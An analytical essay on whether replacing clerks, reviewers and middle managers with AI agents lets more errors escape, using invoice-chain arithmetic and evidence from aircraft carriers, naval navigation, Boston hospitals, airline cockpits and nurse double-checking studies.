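# What Happens to Human Error-Catching When AI Replaces Layers of an Organization

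## What checks an organization has, and which ones AI replacement removes

Most work in an organization passes through several people before it reaches anyone outside, and any of them may notice and correct a mistake. Some have this as their job, like the auditor who samples a company's accounts. Others handle the work for a different reason and speak up when they spot something odd. Companies are now replacing some of these people with AI, often with AI agents (AI models that carry out a task in several steps, using tools, with little human direction). Whether more mistakes then get through depends on which people are replaced, how many mistakes they used to catch, and how many the AI makes in their place.

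### One invoice, three people

Take an invoice for office chairs that arrives at a mid-sized company. A preparer enters it in the payment system: the supplier, the amount, the bank account, the purchase order. A clerk forwards the entry to the department whose budget will pay. There a reviewer compares the entry with the order and approves the payment. (An insurance claim travels much the same way, from the person who writes up the file, through someone who routes it, to an adjuster who signs it off.)

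The reviewer's approval is a **formal check**, a step whose stated purpose is to find errors. The clerk's job is only to send the entry to the right place. Suppose she remembers forwarding an invoice for the same chairs last week and calls the preparer, who deletes the duplicate. That is an **informal check**, one made by someone whose assigned task was something else. It appears in no process chart or job description, and probably in no log, since the preparer just fixed the entry.

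The **catch rate** of a person or system is the share of the errors reaching it that it detects and gets corrected. The remaining share is its miss rate. A clerk who notices the duplicate but forwards it, assuming that somebody more senior knows about it, counts as having missed it. Duplicates that the clerk has already stopped don't count toward the reviewer's catch rate, because they never reach the reviewer. An error that passes every check and reaches the customer, patient or public is an **escaped error**. Here it would be a second payment to the supplier.

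### Four changes that go by one name

"Replacing staff with AI" can mean four different things for this chain, and they do not remove the same checks.

If AI replaces the preparer, the clerk and the reviewer remain, but the number and kind of errors entering the chain change. The company also loses an informal check on the supplier's mistakes, since a human preparer may happen to know that only half the chairs on an invoice arrived. An AI that copies the invoice accurately will copy the supplier's mistakes too, unless the company also gives it the delivery records to compare.

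AI may replace the reviewer. This change is the easiest to see and measure because review is a named step, usually with a record of what the reviewer sent back. Before switching, a company can have the AI and the human check the same invoices for a month and compare what share of the errors each catches.

AI may replace both the person who processes invoices and the person who checks them, leaving one AI system to check the work of another. If the two systems tend to make mistakes on the same invoices, the second will catch fewer of the first one's errors than you would expect from its catch rate.

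The company may instead replace the clerk with an agent, or just a routing rule, that sends each entry straight to the reviewer. Forwarding is faster, and everything in the clerk's job description still gets done. But the company also loses the phone call about the duplicate, which nobody decided to remove.

Managers who mostly relay information are in the clerk's position. In *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, *Fortune*, June 2026), the consultant Bret Greenstein argues that chief executives with AI now learn things as fast as anyone on the team: "You don't really need a translator." He may well be right about the translating, but managers have to read a report before they can translate it, and they sometimes find mistakes when they do.

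Economists have begun to model the removal of layers separately from the automation of tasks. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) calls it "hierarchy substitution". In the model, each worker takes up some of a manager's time, and AI reduces that time, so each manager can coordinate a larger team. If a manager can coordinate S people, a firm with N workers needs log N / log S layers, rounded up. A firm with 1,000 workers therefore needs four layers with teams of six, but three with teams of twelve. The time each worker takes may not fall to zero, because some consequential decisions may still need a person, and this limits team size. The model has no variable for mistakes that managers catch while coordinating, so removing a layer in the model removes only its coordination costs.

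An organization can add formal checks while removing layers of management. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models firms in which people validate what the AI produces. This validation adds to managers' workload but can reduce the number of managers the firm needs. A company could then truthfully say it has added a sign-off step and still have fewer people looking at the work.

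### The arithmetic of escaped errors

The basic formula is short:

escaped errors = errors made × miss rate of the first check × miss rate of the second check × …

and so on for as many checks as the chain has. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices, of which 50 contain an error. The clerk catches 30% of the errors that reach her and the reviewer catches 60%. (These are made-up numbers, chosen to be easy to follow.) The clerk stops 15 of the 50. Of the remaining 35 the reviewer stops 21, and 14 escape. In the formula, that is 50 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 14.

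| Chain | Errors made | Clerk's miss rate | Reviewer's miss rate | Escaped errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human preparer, clerk, reviewer | 50 | 70% | 40% | 14 |
| Human preparer, reviewer, no clerk | 50 | – | 40% | 20 |
| AI preparer, reviewer, no clerk | 20 | – | 40% | 8 |
| The same, but the AI's errors look plausible | 20 | – | 70% | 14 |

Removing the clerk and changing nothing else raises the number of escaped errors from 14 to 20. If the company also brings in an AI preparer that makes only 20 errors, 8 escape, fewer than in the original chain, which had one more person. The last row covers the case where the AI's errors are harder to see than a tired human's because they have the right format, a sensible amount and a supplier that exists. If the reviewer catches only 30% of them, 14 escape, as many as in the original chain, even though the AI makes 60% fewer errors than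 the person it replaced.

The number of escapes the clerk prevents also depends on how many errors are made and how many the reviewer catches. In the original chain she prevents 6 escapes per 1,000 invoices. If an AI makes 20 errors and the reviewer still catches 60%, she would prevent only 2.4. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 30% and hers stays at 30%, she prevents 4.2. An informal check can therefore matter much more when the reviewer is weak, and a company that measures its value before adopting AI may misjudge its value afterwards.

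The company breaks even if the number of errors made falls by the same factor by which the combined miss rate rises. With both clerk and reviewer in place, 28% of errors get through (0.7 × 0.4). With the reviewer alone, 40% do, about 1.4 times as many, so an AI preparer has to reduce the errors from 50 to 35. If the reviewer's catch rate also drops to 30%, then 70% get through, 2.5 times the original share, and the AI has to reduce the errors to 20. The company could also break even without the clerk and with all 50 errors if the reviewer caught 72% of them rather than 60%.

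Total errors can rise even if the AI chain matches or beats the old chain's error rate per invoice. AI makes processing cheaper, and companies tend to do more of what is cheap. If volume grows from 1,000 invoices to 10,000 and the error rates stay the same, the AI chain with the good reviewer lets 80 errors through, compared with 14 from the old chain at its old volume. Each invoice is less likely to go out wrong (0.8% rather than 1.4%), but whoever handles the complaints gets almost six times as many.

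This arithmetic makes two simplifications. First, "errors made" includes errors that the checkers themselves add. A clerk who retypes an entry makes typing errors of her own, and removing her removes those too. Second, the figure of 20 escapes without the clerk assumes that the reviewer would catch 60% of the 15 errors she used to stop, the same rate as for the rest. If the reviewer would catch all 15, escapes stay at 14. If the reviewer would catch none of them, because only the clerk remembered last week's invoice, 29 escape. Where a real company falls in that range depends on whether the two people miss the same errors, which can't be determined from catch rates alone.

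### How far companies have removed layers because of AI

Organizations have probably not gone very far yet in replacing layers with AI. Goldman called the practice "far from mainstream" in June 2026. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, said in the same report that the largest changes were still at technology-forward companies, and that many organizations lacked the systems to automate coordination at scale. AI tools are much more widespread. In May, 47% of US employees said their employer had begun to integrate them, according to Gallup figures in Lin (2026), *'Shock absorbers'*.

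Goldman also cites a much larger figure from the consulting firm Korn Ferry, that 41% of employees say their company trimmed its management layers. Lazarus (2025) published that figure in April 2025, a year before agent tools became suitable for knowledge workers in general, by Greenstein's account. The survey covered more than 15,000 professionals in ten countries, according to *Senior leaders shoulder weight of middle management cuts* in Becker's Hospital Review, but their answers don't establish that AI was the reason for the cuts. *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that a newer Korn Ferry survey puts the share at 42% over two years, and names cost-cutting and faster decisions as causes alongside AI. If the two surveys' questions are comparable, the share barely changed while agents spread.

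The best evidence of a link between AI and the number of layers in a firm comes from *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025), which reconstructed the hierarchies of 3,454 US public firms from the online resumes of 18.1 million employees. The firms had six layers on average and became flatter after adopting AI. But this shows only the order of events, and firms that adopt AI may be reorganizing for other reasons too. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) similarly warns that the flattening described in industry reports can result from growth, restructuring, the wider economy or other technologies.

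Team sizes suggest a change at some companies but not at most. In *Span of Control*, Gallup's Harter found that the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before, while the median stayed at five or six. Much of the rise came from a small number of very large teams, and only 13% of managers oversee 25 or more people.

Counts of job cuts are more recent but bear less directly on the question. US employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, the monthly tally of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, according to Challenger figures reproduced in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026)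 points out that the tally records the reasons employers give, which nobody checks independently. Job cuts also don't necessarily remove a layer, since a company that dismisses half its preparers still has preparers.

Surveys of executives about AI's effect on employment give very different results depending on who is asked. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so the survey doesn't capture effects later in 2026. The research firm Gartner (2026) found that about 80% of organizations already piloting or deploying what it calls autonomous business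 capabilities reported workforce reductions. Evidence on layers in particular consists mainly of expectations. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reported in October that 38% of the 775 leaders in a Conference Board survey expected AI adoption to leave them with fewer middle managers.

These figures count jobs, managers or layers, not checks. The forwarding clerk is not a manager, so her departure would not show up in Korn Ferry's question or Gallup's team sizes. The loss of some formal checks could also go unrecorded. When the internet company Cloudflare cut about a fifth of its workforce in 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those who left were "measurers". He included middle managers in that group, along with internal auditors and the staff who handle revenue recognition (deciding when a sale counts as income). A survey about management layers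 would record the loss of the middle managers but not of the auditors.

### Three views of what goes missing

How much any of this matters depends on what the catch rates really are, and on that there are three views to test:

- Intermediate staff catch a great many errors that nobody assigned them to catch, so a company that removes them will see more errors escape unless the AI makes far fewer.
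- Human layers catch less than their number suggests, so removing some of them costs little, and an AI that makes fewer errors can easily come out ahead.
- The number of checks matters less than their independence, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the next more likely.

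## The view that intermediate staff catch many errors nobody assigned them to catch

The case for keeping people like the forwarding clerk is much older than AI. In his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy, which reformers of government usually try to get rid of. He began with an emergency landing he had been through. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, and the pilot later told Landau that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is "a very redundant system", and he thought this explained why it was reliable.

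**Redundancy** means that more than one person or part can do or check the same thing. Two units may have the same function (duplication) or share only part of their functions (overlap). The clerk and the reviewer in the invoice example overlap, since both read the entry but only the reviewer approves it.

### Landau's case for duplication

Landau argued against an ideal of efficient administration in which every unit has its own function, connects precisely to the next and duplicates nothing. Such an organization works only when all of its units work. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post that applies Landau to US military procurement, gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step succeeds 99% of the time but the whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

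His alternative came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that you can build a reliable system from unreliable parts if you add enough redundancy. Landau was especially struck by how cheap this could be, because adding parts one at a time multiplies reliability. Suppose each check misses 40% of the errors that reach it. Of 100 errors, one check lets 40 through, two let 16 through, three let about 6 through and four let fewer than 3 through. (This holds only if a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by the next more likely, an assumption that matters a great deal later on.)

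Landau also argued that "error could not be detected" in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). The idea is that an organization that does everything once has nothing to compare the result with. The blog's own example is rocket launches, for which the US Defense Department was paying an average of more than $400 million each. In the blogger's view, nobody could have known this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

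Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A payment system can reject an invoice whose lines don't add up without anyone processing the invoice twice. But many errors show up only when one item is compared with another. The duplicate invoice for chairs is an example, because each copy looks correct on its own.

The University of California's *In Memoriam Martin Landau* credits Landau with showing that duplicating important functions makes public organizations more reliable. That seems to overstate what he showed if his support is von Neumann's theorem about components. Unlike components, colleagues in an office can talk each other out of a correct objection, or each assume that the other has looked. Researchers had to observe people at work to learn whether overlap among them works as Landau hoped.

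### A dozen listeners on an aircraft carrier

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied two US aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They cited Landau, and what they saw looked a lot like the redundancy he had argued for. Almost everyone who helps to land an aircraft constantly talks and verifies information over several channels at once. To an outsider it sounds like chatter, but experienced crew members listen for anything that doesn't fit the routine, without following every word, and react almost instantly when they hear it.

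The best example is the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing plane. The crew has to set its four engines for each plane's speed and weight. Setting an engine for too heavy a plane can tear out the tailhook, and setting it for too light a plane can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand in separate compartments, two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be monitoring the exchange. By April 1987 the Enterprise had taken 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had cost it an aircraft.

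Experienced crew members estimated that six or seven serious setting errors had got through in the whole US fleet over twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues used this to put the rate at about one in a million settings. That is an impressive record, but it doesn't show what share of errors the crews caught. A footnote explains that the Navy doesn't require reports of setting errors that someone corrects, so nobody documents them, and the number caught is unknown.

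Some of these checks were formal. The Navy designed the network of listeners so that somebody would notice a mistake, and repeating the settings is a formal check. The informal checks came from people who had other main tasks but happened to know their neighbors' jobs. A ship has no room for extra departments, so the Navy relies on generalist officers, frequent job changes and constant training. Most officers and many senior enlisted men could do several jobs besides their own, and they noticed when someone did one of those jobs wrong. This provides redundancy without extra departments, but it is hard to see on an organization chart, where each person appears once, under one function.

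The crew could also act on what they noticed. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority, and the obligation, to stop flight operations without asking a superior. Officers might review the decision afterwards, but they didn't punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulated one for being right. A clerk who keeps quiet about a duplicate invoice may lack that authority and protection.

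### What high-reliability research claims

The carrier study helped found research on high-reliability organizations, which do complicated and dangerous work with far fewer serious accidents than you would expect. The team was also studying air traffic control and the electricity grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric. They were partly responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and so tightly connected that accidents in them are bound to happen. The high-reliability researchers argued that, despite the danger, the way people watch, question and back each other up can keep accidents rare.

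Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in such organizations treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, watch closely how the work is actually going, and prepare to recover from errors as well as prevent them. When something goes wrong, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. The principles about small failures and watching the work matter most for the forwarding clerk, because both depend on people paying attention to more than their own task.

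It is harder to say how much of the reliability these habits cause. The researchers chose organizations that were already performing well, and without comparable organizations that perform badly, you can't tell whether those lack the habits. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that their research was far from complete, particularly on comparisons. A carrier is also an unusual workplace. Mistakes there can be deadly, and the crew trains constantly, partly because nearly all of it turns over about every forty months. I expect an accounts department to have much less of this informal checking, but none of this research measures the difference.

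### Errors that never leave the chart table

Ship navigation is closer to office work, since it consists mostly of collecting, passing on and calculating with numbers. For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several naval ships during real operations and made audio and video recordings of some of them. They found that the teams made errors at "surprisingly high" rates but detected and corrected virtually all of them, so someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected many errors. The paper describes this pattern without giving counts.

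Near land, the team works out the ship's position from landmarks. Observers view each landmark through a telescopic sight and read off its direction as a three-digit number. A plotter draws each direction as a line on the chart. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter always uses three. They form a small triangle that gets bigger if one of the readings is wrong, so the plotter checks the observers' work in the course of doing his own.

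Onlookers also catch errors. In one case, a ship was already west of its harbor at noon, and a novice had to work out how far west it could sail and still be back at 16:00. The novice measured how far the ship would go in four hours and marked that distance from the harbor entrance. A more experienced sailor who was looking on pointed out that the ship could not reach that mark and be back by 16:00. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship was 10 miles out and made 10 miles an hour. The novice's mark would be 40 miles from the harbor, so the ship would reach it at 15:00 and get back at 19:00. To be back at 16:00, it would have to turn around at 13:30, after sailing another 15 miles.

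Seifert and Hutchins used cases like these to identify four conditions for detecting an error. A person needs access to the error or some sign of it, knowledge of the process or at least an expectation of its result, attention, and the right perspective. Perspective matters because people who use the same number for different purposes notice different errors in it. An observer can report a direction that makes no sense without noticing, because to him it is just three digits on a scale, but the plotter has to draw it as a line on a map, where it may look absurd.

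Navigation teams meet the second condition unusually well because of how they promote people. Novices start by taking readings and move up to processing them, so the person who receives a number has usually had the job of producing it and knows how it can go wrong. The two researchers thought nobody had planned this.

### The four conditions when AI takes over a step

The clerk who spotted the duplicate invoice met all four conditions. She had handled both invoices, she knew that one order for chairs should lead to one bill, she had to read the entry to decide where to send it, and she saw invoices for every department, while the reviewer saw only those for one budget. An AI system that takes over a step in the chain changes each of these conditions, sometimes for the better.

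Access often gets worse for the people who remain. Sailors overhear each other, and Seifert and Hutchins expected people to catch more errors when they work within sight or earshot of one another. An AI preparer works silently, so the people nearby see only the finished entry. It may leave a more detailed log than a human preparer would, but somebody needs a reason to open it. If AI replaces the clerk, the AI's access depends on what the company connects it to. A routing rule that reads only the department code can't detect a duplicate. An agent that can search every past invoice has better access than the clerk, who relied on her memory of last week.

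AI may make mistakes that reviewers don't know to look for. A reviewer who used to prepare invoices knows that people swap digits in account numbers when they hurry. That helps less if the AI never swaps digits but sometimes confuses two suppliers with similar names. An AI that replaces the clerk probably knows more accounting than she does, but it may not know that this supplier has double-billed before, or that the department moved offices in March and doesn't need more chairs, unless someone has told it or the information is in the records.

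AI's clearest advantage is in attention, because it doesn't get bored and a company can have it compare every entry with every earlier one. But the clerk's attention was a by-product of forwarding, so the company never had to decide that somebody should look for duplicates. With AI, somebody usually does have to decide, by writing the instruction or at least by letting the agent raise matters outside its task and sending those messages to a person who will read them. Reviewers' attention is also limited. Seifert and Hutchins warned that a heavy workload can both cause more errors and leave people less able to notice other people's errors. A company that uses AI to process ten times as many invoices with the same reviewers faces this problem.

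Perspective may be the easiest condition to lose without noticing. If one AI system prepares, routes and reviews an invoice, the company still has three steps, but perhaps only one way of looking at the invoice. The company could give the system different data and a different question at each step, much as the plotter has to treat a number as a direction. It would need to test whether that is enough to make the steps miss different errors.

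Some of the ships also addressed part of this problem by appointing an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and only watched how the others did them. This formal check takes up a skilled person who could otherwise help with the work and perhaps prevent some of the errors. Companies that remove informal checks may end up paying for the same kind of post.

### Who caught the errors in two Boston hospitals

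*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) gives counts of who caught which errors in 11 units of two large teaching hospitals in Boston over six months in 1993. Each drug order went through four stages: a physician wrote it, someone transcribed and verified it, the pharmacy dispensed the drug, and a nurse gave it to the patient. Trained nurse investigators visited every unit at least once a day, asked the staff to report errors, and reviewed each patient's record. Other investigators then interviewed the people involved and promised them confidentiality, with physicians questioning physicians and nurses questioning nurses. The researchers counted 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have.

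| Stage where the error occurred | Errors | Intercepted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician ordering | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcription and verification | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse giving the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Of the 63 ordering errors intercepted, nurses caught 55 and pharmacists 8. Without the nurses' catches, as many as 122 ordering errors would have got through instead of 67, depending on how many of the 55 the pharmacists would have caught. Nurses had more chances to catch errors because they handled orders both before and after the pharmacy did, and some errors never reached a pharmacist, so these counts don't show that nurses were better at checking.

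The contrast is greatest at the last stage. When a nurse gave a drug wrongly, no one later in the process could notice, and only 2 of 126 errors were stopped in time. The pattern also holds for wrong doses alone, so it does not arise only because bedside errors are of a different and less visible kind. Colleagues intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that physicians ordered, but only 2 of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug.

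Only a small part of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted errors. If a physician ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, they recorded an error at all three stages, because each person could have prevented the overdose. So some of the 126 bedside errors were failures to catch someone else's mistake, and nobody could have intercepted those afterwards. But only 55 events involved errors at more than one stage. Even if all 55 included a bedside error, excluding those bedside errors would leave 2 catches in 71, or about 3%.

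The interception rates are less certain, because the study depended partly on staff reports. A nurse who stops a bad order can tell an investigator, while an error that nobody notices and that does no visible harm may appear in neither the reports nor the records, which makes the share of caught errors look too high. But if a nurse objected to a physician's wrong telephone order before writing it down, the catch left no record, so Leape and colleagues thought the real interception rate might be considerably higher. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The figures also cover only errors that could have injured someone, so they don't measure how often nurses caught trivial ones.

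The study also doesn't separate assigned checks from unassigned ones. The hospitals expected nurses to check each drug against the patient's recorded allergies, for example. Nurses stopped 10 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients. So some of the 55 catches came from formal checks and some from a nurse thinking that a dose looked odd, in unknown proportions. Removing the nurse would end both kinds of check, but the hospital's list of duties to reassign would include only the formal ones.

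Leape and colleagues produced some of the best numbers in favor of intermediate staff, but they wanted fewer steps. They pointed out that each additional handler can make a mistake as well as catch one. Copying orders by hand had caused most of the 40 errors at the transcription stage, and nobody caught 27 of the 40. The researchers recommended simpler processes and computerized ordering, which would eliminate the copying.

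### Middle managers as a check

*The looming AI risk* (2026), written by the consultant Faisal Hoque and two co-authors and published by the business school IMD, makes a similar argument for middle managers, calling them the organization's conscience. Managers see what a policy does to customers and employees, and they can recognize a case that its writers never anticipated. If they speak up, the company can respond. Hoque and his co-authors fear that software in the managers' place will apply the policy to the unusual case like any other.

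These errors differ from the ones nurses and plotters catch. A harmful policy may be exactly what the company decided, unlike a wrong dose, which departs from what the hospital meant to do. The reviewer at the end of the chain can compare an invoice with its purchase order and find nothing wrong, because the staff correctly followed a bad rule. If managers do catch many errors of this kind, counting mistakes in the finished work will miss most of the managers' value.

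But the article contains very little evidence that they do. Its main case is the US health insurer Cigna, where, according to a 2023 ProPublica investigation, an algorithm picked out claims to deny and physicians signed the denials in batches. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and one of them denied more than 60,000 in a month, which is about 20 hours of work at that pace. Cigna hadn't removed these physicians, though. It had kept them as a formal check but given them almost no time. They couldn't use their knowledge because they paid the claims so little attention and didn't open the patients' files. If anything, the case supports the view that human layers catch less than we suppose.

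IMD gives no count of problems that managers noticed, and no comparison between companies that kept the layer and companies that cut it. The examples of the carriers, ships and hospitals make the argument somewhat plausible, but managers differ from those crews and nurses. A nurse can see the drug and the patient, while a manager often works from a summary that may already omit the error. However, a manager who reads reports from several teams may notice a contradiction between two of them that neither team could see. Managers who once did the work themselves are in the plotter's position, unlike managers hired from outside. A manager with twelve direct reports has half as much time to review each person's work as one with six, so a company can weaken this check by enlarging teams, even without removing the layer completely.

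## The view that human layers catch fewer errors than supposed

In Landau's arithmetic, every extra check is one more chance to stop an error. Critics of redundancy reply that an extra check can also cause errors, and that people look less carefully when they know somebody else will look too. If the critics are right, a company with five layers may catch only slightly more errors than a company with two, and could remove three layers with little loss.

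### Safeguards that cause accidents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*, the book the high-reliability researchers were answering, that redundancy and other safeguards make a system more complicated and that some of them therefore create new kinds of accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

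Extra parts also need managing. As Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option*, an aircraft with several engines needs a system that detects which one has failed and compensates for it, and that system can fail too. Engineers can't solve this problem by giving the system a backup, because something would then have to manage the backup. In an office, two reviewers who disagree need a third person to decide between them.

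But Perrow's theory fits a payments department less well than a reactor. He was writing about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast, can't wait, and spread trouble before anyone can step in, whereas an invoice can wait a day. Perrow thought people in loosely coupled systems have a better chance of finding backups that nobody planned, according to extracts in the blog post *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). The clerk's phone call about the duplicate is one such backup. AI could tighten the coupling, since an agent that pays an invoice seconds after it arrives leaves nobody time to notice that it duplicates one from last week.

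Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's criticism of redundancy compelling, but object that he considered no other way to make a system safer. Engineers can often remove the chance of error instead of adding redundancy, for example by using plugs that fit only the right socket.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming had made a similar point about factories in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), where he told managers to stop depending on mass inspection for quality. By the time an inspector finds a defect, the factory has already paid to make it, and finding it doesn't improve the process that will make the next one. He also thought that two inspectors could be less reliable than one, because each relies on the other. For the duplicate invoice, his advice would favor a payment system that refuses a second bill for the same order, or a preparer (human or AI) who makes fewer mistakes. But Deming made an exception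 for work in which mistakes are inevitable and intolerable, and one of his examples was paperwork in banks and insurance companies.

### How backups weaken each other

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. He was warning against the rush to post more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

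Backups can be connected in ways that are not obvious. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an airliner on which 40% of engine failures, for instance those that start fires, also destroy the other engines. If each engine failed on 10% of flights, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, a plane with one engine would crash on 10% of flights, one with two engines on 8.2% and one with three on 11.5%. Boeing used this type of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

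People, unlike engines, also know about their backups and may leave the work to them. The designer Don Norman discussed this in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), using NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspected that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers, but they could equally have missed it because they all worked from the same documents.

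Finally, people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, four senior managers at the company that made its booster rockets initially wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal behind the first. The cold disabled both seals. A preparer who enters invoices faster because a reviewer will check them is also relying on a backup, though less is at stake.

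Nobody knows how strong these effects are, and the strength of shirking determines whether extra people help. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are 0% effective. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small change to the model prevents this collapse. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's remaining effectiveness by 15%, five guards together are 92% effective, and adding more reduces that figure only slowly. Bunn noted that there was no public data on the real strength of the effect. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a security force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't supply the missing data.

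If people shirk a lot because they rely on other layers to catch errors, removing a layer should make the remaining people more careful. A reviewer who had relied on the clerk might then catch enough extra errors to make up for the clerk's absence, but one who never knew what the clerk caught has no reason to change.

### What two pilots catch

Airline pilots have good reason to check each other well, because they are trained to do it and their own safety depends on it. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) reports what cockpit observers saw on 60 flights at three airlines. The observers recorded 899 deviations from procedure, between one and 38 per flight. They also tracked whether crews corrected the deviations, and found that crews caught 18% of them.

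| Kind of deviation | Number | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating procedures | 314 | over 35% |
| Use of checklists | 194 | over 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | about 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

The overall figure makes pilots look worse than they are, because many of the deviations were lapses in checking, such as failing to watch the instruments, rather than errors in flying the plane. In 137 cases a pilot omitted or delayed a callout 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude, which can be sensible when there is something more urgent to do. Excluding those cases raises the share of deviations caught to at most about 21%. The 35% for operating procedures is a fairer estimate of how often one pilot corrects the other's work. Crews did better when someone had set a system wrongly, catching slightly more than half of 62 cases, but two trained people sitting next to each other still failed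 to catch the rest.

Pilots did not always carry out checks as intended. The airlines wanted them to set the controls from memory and then verify them with a checklist. In 48 cases, pilots skipped or shortened the first step and set the controls while reading the checklist, so they looked once instead of twice. In another 43, a pilot answered a checklist item without properly looking. One captain answered "Closed" to a question about the doors while looking down at his flight bag. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught it.

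Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of those that captains made, although both groups made about the same number. The observers couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or noticed it and kept quiet. Captains usually have more experience, so the gap may exist only because they notice more. At the other extreme, if first officers noticed just as much and captains always spoke up, first officers kept quiet about more than half of the deviations they noticed. Berman and Dismukes attribute the gap to the difficulty of challenging a captain. Earlier studies of simulator flights and accidents found a similar gap.

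In a company, the people below a senior manager may be the only ones who see that manager's work before it has consequences. If they resemble first officers, they catch fewer of the manager's errors than the manager catches of theirs, so removing them lets through fewer additional errors than you might expect. But the errors they do catch may be ones that nobody else could stop.

### A second nurse at the bedside

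For decades, children's hospitals have required a second nurse to check many drugs before the first nurse gives them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, tested whether this works. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

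Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent double check for only 36 of these (1%). For 92.5% they did a **primed check**, in which the first nurse shares information that can influence the second, such as the dose the first nurse calculated. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

The required checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error with a check were 0.89 times the odds without one. The uncertainty range for this odds ratio was 0.65 to 1.21, so the checks could have been fairly useful or slightly harmful. With only 231 doses to compare against, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nurses may also have skipped the check for the doses they considered safest, which would make checking look less useful than it was. The 36 independent checks were too few to show how well independent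 checking works.

The Australian double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. If those double checks took as long as the Australian ones, preventing each error would require about 124 hours of checking.

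Other research doesn't settle the matter. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three showed fewer errors with double checks, another showed no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, gives mixed evidence. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check didn't differ significantly from units that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checking made the difference. The units also reported their own errors, and some may just be better at reporting.

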